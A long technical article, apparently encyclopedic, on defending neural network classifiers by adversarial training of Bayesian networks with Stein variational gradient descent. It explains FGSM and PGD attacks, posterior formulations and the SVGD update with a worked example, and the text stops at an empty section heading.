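# Adversarial training of Bayesian neural networks with Stein variational gradient descent

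## Evasion attacks, adversarial training and distributions over weights

Adversarial training of Bayesian neural networks with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) is a method for making classifiers harder to fool. In adversarial training, a network learns from inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Bayesian learning replaces the single trained network with a distribution over many possible networks and averages their predictions. SVGD approximates this distribution by training a small set of networks together while pushing them apart. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) combined these methods for image classifiers in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, and later work applied the combination to malware detectors.

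A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible class. Its output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, gives the direction of each step. Attackers also use a gradient, but they hold the weights fixed and take the slopes with respect to the input.

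### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The attack leaves the model unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with training, for instance by inserting or modifying training samples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its examples of evasion include printed eyeglass frames that cause errors in face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs that cause a classifier to mislabel them. Researchers described such attacks on spam filters as early as 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients.

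A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the weights. For a Bayesian model, this includes the prior and the posterior (both explained below), as *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) specifies. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers test against it because it approximates the worst case.

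A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute network, running a white-box attack on it, and submitting the result to the real target. This can work because, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, networks with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. This is a problem for any defence that relies on having several networks.

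The attack budget, written ε, caps the size of the change. Work on images mostly measures the change by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as none moves by more than ε. Experiments usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, while ordinary image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. One stored step is therefore 1/255, or about 0.004. The budget of 0.035 that Doan and colleagues use comes to 0.035 × 255 ≈ 8.9 steps, about 9/255. The usual benchmark budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. The two are close, but an accuracy measured at one is not quite comparable with an accuracy measured at the other. (Malware needs a different sort of limit, since the altered program still has to run.)

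### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

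They attribute the success of so crude a step to networks behaving in a roughly linear way. Suppose a model scores an input by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding the results, and suppose the weights have average size m. The FGSM step then shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values even when the budget ε is fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images.

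FGSM trusts the slope at the starting point for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, so the attack never exceeds the budget. The attack normally starts at a random point inside the allowed region. A typical setting for a budget of 8/255 is ten steps of 2/255.

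PGD can still stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar losses, without extreme outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The evidence is good for the networks they examined, but it is not a proof, and the conjecture is less safe when a defence makes the gradients uninformative.

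### Adversarial training

The same work gave adversarial training its standard form, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that does the most damage for a given image and the current weights. In the outer problem, the defender looks for weights that make this worst-case damage small on average over the data. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with their attacked versions while keeping the correct labels, and takes one ordinary training step on them. This step changes the weights slightly, so the algorithm starts the attack afresh for the next batch.

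If the inner maximisation were exact, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could cause much damage. PGD finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so the resulting robustness has to be tested empirically. A ten-step PGD attack also makes each training iteration take about nine times as much compute as a normal one, according to an estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

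The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget ε. A weak attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that most evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four different attacks, for this reason. They also object to ranking defences at a single budget, because the ranking can change with ε.

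On RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, the top CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 8/255 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. It reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 53.44% over the 98 defended networks in that category.

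An undefended network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack, where the entry for Mądry and colleagues' original method scores 44.04%. Improvements since then have come largely from bigger networks and much more training data, with the leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel also finds that, on clean images, defended CIFAR-10 networks are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones of the same or similar architecture.

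Scaling up adversarial training will probably not close the gap on its own. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. In a small experiment, people also scored around 90% on the attacked images, apparently because about a tenth of those images no longer look like their labelled class. Reaching even that level by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate at about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. One candidate for a better method is to replace the single network with a distribution over networks.

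### A distribution over weights

Bayesian learning begins with a prior, p(θ), a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

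p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z, where Z = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Weights that fit the data well and are plausible under the prior get high posterior probability. Ordinary training keeps a single point from all this, roughly the top of one peak. A Bayesian neural network keeps the distribution and averages over it when it predicts:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ)

A computer can evaluate the sum on the right by drawing n complete sets of weights θᵢ from the posterior, running the input through each network, and averaging the n predicted probabilities. The average is over predictions rather than weights because two good networks can have weights so different that a network halfway between them is useless.

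The integral Z is hard to compute because it runs over every possible setting of every weight. A grid with only ten values for each of 100 weights would already have 10¹⁰⁰ points, and the networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study have between 6 million and 316 million weights. There is also no formula for Z, because a network's output depends on its weights in a non-linear way. The posterior has many separate regions of high probability, called modes, so an accurate description of one can give little information about the rest. However, Z is the same for all θ, so it drops out of the gradient of log p(θ | D). An algorithm can therefore find which direction increases the posterior without knowing Z, and both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and SVGD depend on this.

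Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating motion. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability, gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and then accepts or rejects the end point. If this is repeated long enough, the accepted positions become samples from the exact posterior. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) call HMC the gold standard for this reason in *Attacking Bayes*, but note that in practice it works only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights. This limit rules out the networks at the top of the robustness leaderboard.

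Variational inference gives up exactness for speed. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions q(θ) and searches for the member closest to the posterior, by maximising

E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. In Bayes by Backprop, each weight has its own independent Gaussian, so training adjusts a mean and a spread for every weight, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. This scales to large networks, but a single Gaussian has only one peak, so the fit tends to settle around one mode of the posterior and miss the others, a form of mode collapse. Networks sampled from q are then slight variations on one network. Adv-BNN, the 2019 method that Doan and colleagues set out to improve on, combines this kind of approximation with adversarial training.

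A deep ensemble is even cruder, but often hard to beat. It averages the predictions of several networks trained independently from different random starting weights. Because the starting points differ, the networks can end up in different modes, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. But nothing in the procedure makes the trained networks representative of the posterior or prevents two of them from learning much the same function. SVGD resembles a deep ensemble with an added force that keeps its members apart, so a deep ensemble is the natural comparison for it. If an equally large ensemble trained on equally strong attacks gives the same benefit, that benefit comes from averaging rather than from SVGD.

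### Why an average might be harder to attack

One set of weights defines one decision boundary, the surface among possible inputs where the predicted class changes. Doan and colleagues argue that an attacker can push an input across a single boundary fairly easily, especially if the attack allows larger perturbations than training did. The average prediction of many networks with different boundaries should be harder to change, because a perturbation tuned to one network may have little effect on the others.

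The linear model from earlier shows roughly how large the effect is. Two linear classifiers might have weights that all have size m, with signs that agree on only half of the pixels. A perturbation built against the first then shifts its score by εmn and leaves the second's unchanged, because the contributions cancel. An attacker who targets the average of the two scores can shift it by at most half of εmn. With ten classifiers whose signs are unrelated, the largest possible shift of the average falls to about a quarter of εmn. Averaging doesn't help if all the signs agree.

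Real networks trained on the same data seem close to that last case, since transfer attacks would otherwise fail. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that averaging models does not significantly reduce their vulnerability. Making the networks Bayesian is not enough either. Feng and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks that had no adversarial training, including small ones sampled with HMC, and simple PGD attacks broke them all. The SVGD methods therefore rely on a narrower hope, that few perturbations will fool most of the networks at once if every network trains on attacked inputs and a repulsive force keeps the networks apart.

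## What it means to learn a posterior from attacked data

An SVGD-based defence treats its networks as samples from a posterior. The ordinary posterior p(θ | D) is a poor choice for this, because the small networks that Feng and colleagues sampled from it with HMC still fell to simple PGD attacks. Doan and colleagues therefore aim for a different distribution, the posterior given attacked data:

p(θ | D_adv) = (1/Z) · p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢᵃᵈᵛ, θ)

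Here xᵢᵃᵈᵛ is the attacked version of training image xᵢ, yᵢ is the image's original, correct label, and D_adv is the set of all such pairs. Z again makes the total probability equal one. The loss L is minus the log probability of the correct label, so taking logarithms gives

log p(θ | D_adv) = log p(θ) − Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢᵃᵈᵛ, yᵢ) − log Z

With a Gaussian prior, the peak of this distribution is the network that adversarial training with a penalty on large weights looks for.

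Learning a posterior from attacked images is problematic because adversarial training keeps regenerating the images against the current weights. If they were generated once, against an unrelated network, this would be ordinary Bayesian learning on an unusual dataset.

### Data that move with the weights

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by how well each explains the same evidence. In adversarial training, the attacked image is xᵢ + δ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ), where the perturbation δ depends on the weights θ being tested. Each candidate θ is therefore tested on its own dataset, built to make it fail. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a sentence but keep the notation p(θ | D_adv), which doesn't show it.

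A small example shows that the product above is no longer a likelihood. Suppose a two-class network gives class A a probability of 0.7 on a clean image, and an attacker can move this anywhere between 0.5 and 0.85 within the budget. If the correct label is A, the attacker lowers the probability of A, and the factor in the product is 0.5. If the correct label is B, the attacker raises it, and the factor is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. A likelihood's probabilities for the possible labels must sum to one, but these sum to 0.65. The missing 0.35 is the width of the range over which the attacker can move the prediction. It is larger for more sensitive networks, so unlike Z it does not cancel when we compare two sets of weights.

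Training can still have a well-defined target. If the attack always finds the true worst case, we can drop D_adv and write

p_rob(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp( −Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) )

This is a fixed function of θ and the clean data. The usual training step holds the attacked images fixed while it changes the weights. It still uses the correct gradient of log p_rob because, by Danskin's theorem, the worst-case loss has the same gradient in the weights as the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed.

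Doan and colleagues' method doesn't quite fit this description either. It attacks each image with a single perturbation, computed from a gradient averaged over all the particles. The attacked images depend on every particle, so the target for one particle shifts whenever the others move.

### Sampling weights and attacks in turn

One way to deal with the dependence is to give the attacked dataset a probability distribution of its own, as Ye and Zhu (2018) did in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*. They describe a game between two players. The attacker sees the weights and draws an attacked dataset D̃, favouring datasets that cause a high total loss but differ little from the original:

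p(D̃ | θ, D) ∝ exp( L(D̃; θ) − η · c(D̃, D) )

The learner sees D̃ and draws weights that do well on it:

p(θ | D̃) ∝ exp( −L(D̃; θ) ) · p(θ)

The function c is the penalty for changing the data, and η sets its weight. In the version Ye and Zhu ran, c is the squared distance between attacked and original inputs, as seunghan96 summarises in the reading notes *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*. This makes large changes improbable rather than forbidden. Ye and Zhu wanted this because standard adversarial training prepares for the worst case within a fixed limit on changes and may fail badly against an attacker who exceeds it.

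Their algorithm alternates between the two draws. This is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample two unknowns together by drawing each in turn given the latest value of the other. If the rules for both draws come from one joint distribution, the pairs eventually follow that distribution, and the weights alone follow a genuine posterior.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) prove in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that the two rules above do not come from one joint distribution. Any joint distribution that yields the learner's rule must have the form exp(−L(D̃; θ)) · p(θ) · g(D̃, D), where g does not involve θ. For fixed θ, the attacker's rule would then be proportional to exp(−L(D̃; θ)) · g(D̃, D). To match the rule that Ye and Zhu gave the attacker, g would have to be exp(2L(D̃; θ) − η · c(D̃, D)), which does involve θ. The rules conflict because the learner's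 makes pairs of weights and data with a low loss more probable, while the attacker's makes pairs with a high loss more probable, and one joint distribution cannot do both.

The alternation may still converge and produce useful networks, and Arce and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But the resulting weights are not samples from any stated posterior. In 2018, a conference reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* had already complained that it lacked an analysis of the joint posterior, and asked for a clear account of what the algorithm was meant to reach.

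### The worst case inside a variational objective

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, do not sample the attack. They take the objective of variational inference and insert a worst case into its first term, the one that rewards fitting the data:

maximise over q: Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E_q[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ, θ) ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

As in Bayes by Backprop, q has a separate Gaussian for each weight. Each training step first runs a PGD attack that draws fresh weights from q at each of its iterations. The step then holds the attacked images fixed and updates the means and spreads of the Gaussians.

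The minimum is outside the expectation, so the attacker must choose one perturbation per image for the whole distribution. Suppose q gives equal probability to two networks. One perturbation raises the first network's loss to 3 and leaves the second's at 0, and another does the reverse. The best shared perturbation causes an average loss of 1.5, whereas an attacker who could choose separately for each network would cause an average loss of 3. The shared attack is more realistic, since a real attacker submits a single input to the averaged model. Its theoretical drawback is that the objective no longer splits into the separate scores for each network that p_rob requires.

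Liu and colleagues also multiply the KL term, which keeps q close to the prior, by a factor κ between 0 and 1, because the term was too strong for small datasets or large networks. If q could take any shape, the best q for a fixed set of attacked images would be proportional to p(θ) · p(D_adv | θ)^(1/κ). Setting κ to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training image ten times. The fitted distribution becomes narrower than one copy of the data would justify, and its width depends on a number chosen for performance.

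The Gaussian also introduces error because it treats all weights as independent. Liu and colleagues concede that this can be far from true in convolutional networks, where weights in the same filter seem to be highly correlated. They accepted the error for speed.

### The attacked input as a hidden variable

Bayes' rule applies again if the attacked input enters the model as something nobody observed. Arce and colleagues keep the clean pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) as the data and suppose that each label came from an unrecorded, attacked version x′ᵢ of the image. A distribution p(x′ | x, θ), which they call the adversarial channel, describes how the attacker turns x into x′. The likelihood of a label averages over everything the attacker might have done:

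p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) = ∫ p(yᵢ | x′, θ) p(x′ | xᵢ, θ) dx′

and the posterior over weights is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ E over x′ ~ p(x′ | xᵢ, θ) of [ p(yᵢ | x′, θ) ]

The data stay fixed. The weights affect only how probable each attack is, and a probabilistic model can include that dependence. Unlike the worst-case formula, the likelihood also sums to one over the labels, because the label probabilities do so for any given x′ and averaging over x′ preserves the sum.

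That last step works only if the channel has no access to the label. Arce and colleagues recover ordinary adversarial training as a limiting case by letting the channel always return the worst-case input and keeping only the most probable θ. But they choose that input using the correct label yᵢ, so strictly speaking the channel falls outside their own model, and the label probabilities again sum to less than one. The framework therefore gives a proper posterior for attackers who behave randomly given the image and the network, but not for the worst-case attacker of standard adversarial training.

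For training, Arce and colleagues again fit a Gaussian q. The log of an average is awkward to estimate from samples, so they maximise a lower bound that averages the log instead:

E_q[ Σᵢ E_x′[ log p(yᵢ | x′, θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

In practice, this means drawing weights from q, drawing a random attack against those weights, and taking a gradient step. Adv-BNN has the same KL term but uses a single worst-case perturbation instead of this objective's average over attacks.

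Their main experiment used a small convolutional Bayesian network on MNIST, with attacks of up to 2 in Euclidean distance. The undefended network classified 96% of clean digits correctly but only 6% after a 50-step PGD attack. A version of adversarial training that used one-step attacks on half of each batch scored 87% and 14%. Adding Gaussian noise to those one-step attacks, which turns them into a random channel, raised the scores to 96% and 67%. A mixture of attack types did slightly better, with 97% and 70%, although it included PGD, the attack used in the test. The mixture also gave better probabilities under attack. Its negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes, was 2.9, compared with 14.9 for adversarial training.

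The baseline is weak, so the jump from 14% to 67% is less convincing support for modelling uncertainty about the attacker than it looks. The baseline trains on one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues' standard method trains on multi-step attacks. According to *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that one-step training becomes as effective as PGD training if the attack starts from a random point. The Gaussian noise may have much the same effect as that random start. A comparison with multi-step adversarial training would help to settle this.

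The same framework includes a defence that trains on clean data and acts only at test time. It treats each received image as possibly attacked and averages the predictions for all training images, giving more weight to those that an attack could plausibly have turned into the received image. The better of its two versions reached 81% accuracy under PGD, the highest in the comparison, but only 89% on clean digits. It also needs the whole training set to classify each image, which limits its use on larger problems.

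### Particles over inputs

Bayesian methods can also describe the attack while leaving the network as a single set of weights. Ding and colleagues replace the inner maximum of adversarial training with an integral:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ ∫ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) π(δ | xᵢ, yᵢ, θ) dδ, where π(δ | x, y, θ) ∝ exp( β · L(θ, x + δ, y) ) for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

N is the number of training examples, and β sets how sharply the attacker concentrates on damaging perturbations. As β grows, π piles up on the worst case and the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. As β approaches zero, the attack becomes uniform random noise. The integral changes smoothly with θ, and its gradient has two parts:

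E_π[ ∇L ] + β · Cov_π( L, ∇L )

The first part is the usual gradient, averaged over attacks. The second part appears because changing the weights also changes which attacks the attacker prefers, so this method explicitly accounts for how the attacked data depend on θ.

Ding and colleagues built an algorithm called Abram to estimate these averages. It maintains many perturbations and moves each one to increase the loss, adding some random noise and keeping it within the allowed region, while it updates the weights to reduce the loss. They prove that, as the number of perturbations grows, the algorithm's behaviour approaches that described by a limiting equation, and that under strong assumptions this limit converges exponentially fast to the best weights. The assumptions cover only fairly simple problems and exclude typical deep networks.

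In experiments, Abram was less robust than plain adversarial training with one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its network had 11.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.7% for the one-step method, although it did better on clean images (65.4% against 55.6%). This is probably partly because the setting β = 1 favors high-loss perturbations only mildly. An image has thousands of pixel values, and very few of the possible perturbations come near the worst one, so with a mild preference the sampled perturbations are close to random noise.

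SVGD can also work on inputs. In *Particle-based Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization*, Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues (2022) define a distribution over the adversarial examples around an image and use SVGD to draw several of them at once. The repulsive term pushes these attacks apart, so training covers different ways of fooling one network. They also add a penalty that makes the distribution more even, which smooths the network's output around each image. Their method uses the same algorithm and much of the same vocabulary as Doan and colleagues' method, but it runs one network at test time, while Doan and colleagues average several.

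The methods differ in where they place a distribution:

| Method | Weights | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and Zhu | Sampled | Sampled, with a cost for distance |
| Liu and colleagues (Adv-BNN) | One Gaussian | One worst case against the whole Gaussian |
| Arce and colleagues (defence in training) | One Gaussian | Random, averaged out |
| Ding and colleagues (Abram) | One network | Sampled by noisy gradient steps |
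| Nguyen-Duc and colleagues | One network | Sampled by SVGD |
| Doan and colleagues | Several networks, moved by SVGD | One worst case against the set |

From here on, "particle" again means a complete set of network weights.

### Is this still Bayesian inference?

Feng and colleagues argue that Adv-BNN and Doan and colleagues' method are not Bayesian inference in the standard sense. Their argument starts from an identity that holds for any distribution q:

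log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the first two terms on the right, which form the variational objective, lowers the last one, the distance from q to the true posterior. This is the only justification for calling variational inference an approximation to Bayes. Feng and colleagues point out that both methods replace the data inside the likelihood with adversarial examples made during training and add a regularisation term. After these changes, the identity no longer links the objective to the posterior, so they conclude that the solution does not approximate the exact posterior of the original model. They say the same of a method by Wicker and colleagues (2021) that trains networks for certified robustness.

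Liu and colleagues had offered a partial defence in advance. An attack can only lower the log probability of the correct labels, so their objective is never larger than the ordinary variational one, and they describe it as an even looser lower bound on log p(D). This is true but does not answer the objection. Write G(q) for the total drop in expected log probability that the attacker can cause. Before the extra factor κ comes in, maximising their objective is the same as minimising

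KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) + G(q)

The learned distribution is a compromise between staying close to the ordinary posterior and resisting attack, and a larger attack budget moves it further from that posterior.

Feng and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but the departure from the ordinary posterior may not be a fault, since they also found that networks sampled from that posterior are easy to fool. A defence that approximated it perfectly would have the same weakness. Their objection is stronger against Doan and colleagues' explanation of why these defences work, which is that SVGD captures the posterior's many modes more faithfully than a Gaussian can. This explanation only makes sense if there is a definite posterior to capture.

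The best reply is that Bayes' rule is one case of a broader and well-studied recipe. Take any loss, and look for the distribution ρ that minimises

E_ρ[ Σᵢ loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) ] + KL(ρ ‖ p(θ))

The solution is proportional to p(θ) · exp(−Σᵢ loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)), which statisticians call a Gibbs posterior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is the ordinary posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the worst loss an attacker could cause and obtains a distribution of the same form as p_rob. This distribution is defined by the clean data and the worst-case loss, not by an attacked dataset, so it stays fixed during inference.

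This distribution also has a guarantee called a PAC-Bayes bound. With high probability over the choice of training data, the average worst-case loss on new data is at most the average worst-case loss on the training data plus two terms. One grows with the distribution's distance from the prior and shrinks as the dataset grows, and the other reflects how variable the loss is. The bound doesn't require the prior to be correct, but Sabanayagam and colleagues prove their version only for linear regression with a sufficiently narrow Gaussian prior. In that setting, the effect of the worst attack has a simple formula: it adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of every prediction error. No such formula exists for a deep network, where PGD may miss the worst case.

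On all seven regression datasets tested, the robust posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary posterior, but the margins were small. The largest was 1.218 against 1.254, and the smallest was 1.2175 against 1.2194, which is well within the variation between runs.

The reply applies to a set of networks only if each network is attacked separately. With a shared attack, the corresponding problem is to minimise the worst-case average loss plus the KL term. This problem is also sensible, and it has at most one solution because the objective is strictly convex in the distribution. But that solution is generally not p_rob, and an algorithm that fixes one shared perturbation at a time may not find it.

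A Gibbs posterior also loses the calibration guarantee of an ordinary posterior. If the prior and the likelihood are both correct, events to which an ordinary posterior assigns 80% probability happen 80% of the time, on average over the problems that the prior describes. The proof treats the weights and labels as draws from one joint distribution, which exp(−loss) need not define. In the two-class example, we could divide the worst-case values of 0.5 and 0.15 by their sum, 0.65, so that they add to 1, and move the 0.65 into the prior as a penalty on sensitive networks. That would make p_rob an ordinary posterior, but for a model that gives class A a probability of 0.5/0.65 ≈ 0.77, while the defence would still report the network's own output of 0.7.

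The width of the distribution also becomes a free choice. The general definition, as in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), multiplies the loss by a learning rate ω. Ordinary Bayesian inference fixes ω at 1, but a general loss has no natural scale. When the data outweigh the prior and the distribution is roughly Gaussian, its variance halves if ω doubles, even with no new data. Adv-BNN's factor κ is equivalent to setting ω = 1/κ.

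For neural networks, the loss of calibration may matter less than it sounds, since few people believe that a Gaussian prior over millions of weights is correct. It matters most when a defence uses disagreement between its particles to measure uncertainty, because that disagreement depends partly on the choice of ω.

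## How Stein variational gradient descent moves a set of networks

SVGD needs only the gradient of its target's log probability. This gradient does not depend on Z, so the target can be the ordinary posterior or a distribution such as p_rob. Below, p(θ) stands for any fixed target, although in adversarial training the target changes as the networks change.

*Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu and Wang, 2016) presented the algorithm as a counterpart of gradient descent for distributions. It moves a set of particles in the direction that most quickly lowers the divergence KL(q ‖ p) between their current distribution q and the target p.

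### How a small move changes the divergence

It is easiest to start with infinitely many particles, so that q is a smooth density. Suppose every particle takes a small step:

θ → θ + τ φ(θ)

Here τ is the step size, and φ is a function that gives each point in weight space a direction and a speed. The divergence is the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ) over the particles, and the step changes both logarithms. A particle's log p rises by about τ φ(θ) · ∇ log p(θ), the slope in the direction of travel times the distance. Its log q falls if the particles around it move apart, because the same particles then fill a larger volume. By the change-of-variables formula, the fall is about τ div φ(θ). The divergence div φ adds up ∂φₗ/∂θₗ over all the weights and measures how fast the flow spreads out. Together,

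KL after the step ≈ KL before − τ · E_q[ φ(θ) · ∇ log p(θ) + div φ(θ) ]

Liu and Wang prove that the expectation is the exact rate of decrease as τ goes to zero. It shows that the particles can get closer to the target by moving toward higher probability density and by spreading out.

For example, suppose there is a single weight, the target is a standard normal, and the particles follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The function φ(θ) = θ stretches the particles away from zero. The expectation is then 1 − v, so stretching improves the match when the particles are too tightly packed (v < 1) and worsens it when they are too spread out (v > 1). At v = 1, stretching makes no difference to first order. This is a case of Stein's identity, by which the expectation is zero for every smooth φ that does not grow too quickly when q equals p, so no small move can improve the match.

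### Finding the best direction

Doubling φ doubles the rate of decrease, so we must limit the size of φ before we can define the best one. If size means the average squared length of φ over the particles, the best direction is ∇ log p(θ) − ∇ log q(θ). We can't use this direction for a finite set of networks. *Improved Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Banerjee, Balasubramanian and Ghosal, 2024) points out that a finite set of points has no density, so there is no log q to differentiate.

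Liu and Wang get around this by allowing only functions built from a kernel. Their usual choice is

k(θ, θ′) = exp( −‖θ − θ′‖² / h )

which is 1 when two particles coincide and fades towards 0 as they move apart, over a distance set by the bandwidth h. Each component of φ must be a weighted sum of such bumps centred at various points, or a limit of such sums. These functions form what mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It has an inner product ⟨·,·⟩ with the property that f(θ) = ⟨f, k(θ, ·)⟩, so taking the inner product of f with the bump centred at θ gives the value of f at θ. Derivatives of f work the same way, with the derivative of the bump in place of the bump. Substituting these into the expectation above gives

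E_q[ φ · ∇ log p + div φ ] = ⟨φ, φ*⟩

where φ*(·) = E_{θ∼q}[ k(θ, ·) ∇ log p(θ) + ∇_θ k(θ, ·) ]

Among functions φ of a given length, the inner product with φ* is largest when φ points the same way as φ*. So φ* is the direction of steepest descent. It contains no log q, only an average over q, and n particles can supply that average. The update for particle i is therefore

θᵢ ← θᵢ + (τ/n) Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ log p(θⱼ) + ∇_{θⱼ} k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ]

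At each step, the algorithm computes one ordinary gradient per network, measures the distance between every pair of weight vectors, and combines the results to move all the networks at once. With a large dataset, it can estimate the gradients from a small batch of examples if it scales the batch's contribution up to the size of the full dataset.

### The two terms, and one step by hand

The first term in the sum moves particle i along an average of all the particles' gradients, with more weight on those of nearby particles. The second, repulsive term pushes particle i away from particle j, and for the kernel above it equals (2/h)(θᵢ − θⱼ) k(θⱼ, θᵢ). The push is zero when the two particles coincide, strongest at a distance of √(h/2), and negligible far beyond that.

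The balance between the gradient term and the repulsion term depends on the scale of log p. Raising the learning rate ω of a Gibbs posterior strengthens the loss gradients but leaves the repulsion unchanged, so the particles settle closer together. Averaging the loss over 50,000 training images when the target is defined with a sum makes the loss gradients 50,000 times smaller, so the particles settle farther apart.

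Two particles on a line can illustrate the update. Suppose the target is a standard normal, for which ∇ log p(x) = −x, and the particles are at 0.5 and 1.5. The kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the particles (so h = 2), and the step size is 0.5. The particles are 1 apart, so the kernel between them is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607.

| | Particle at 0.5 | Particle at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −0.500 | −1.500 |
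| Other particle's gradient × 0.607 | −0.910 | −0.303 |
| Repulsion | −0.607 | +0.607 |
| Update direction (sum divided by 2) | −1.008 | −0.598 |
| New position | −0.004 | 1.201 |

Both particles move towards the peak at zero, but the one in front moves faster because its neighbour pushes it forward, and the one behind moves more slowly. The gap grows from 1 to about 1.2. Without the repulsive term, the directions would be −0.705 and −0.902, and the gap would shrink to about 0.9. Further steps without this term would bring the particles together at zero.

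With repulsion, the pair ends up at about −0.74 and 0.74, where the two terms cancel. The pair is centred correctly, but its standard deviation is only 0.74, against 1 for the target.

### The original bandwidth rule

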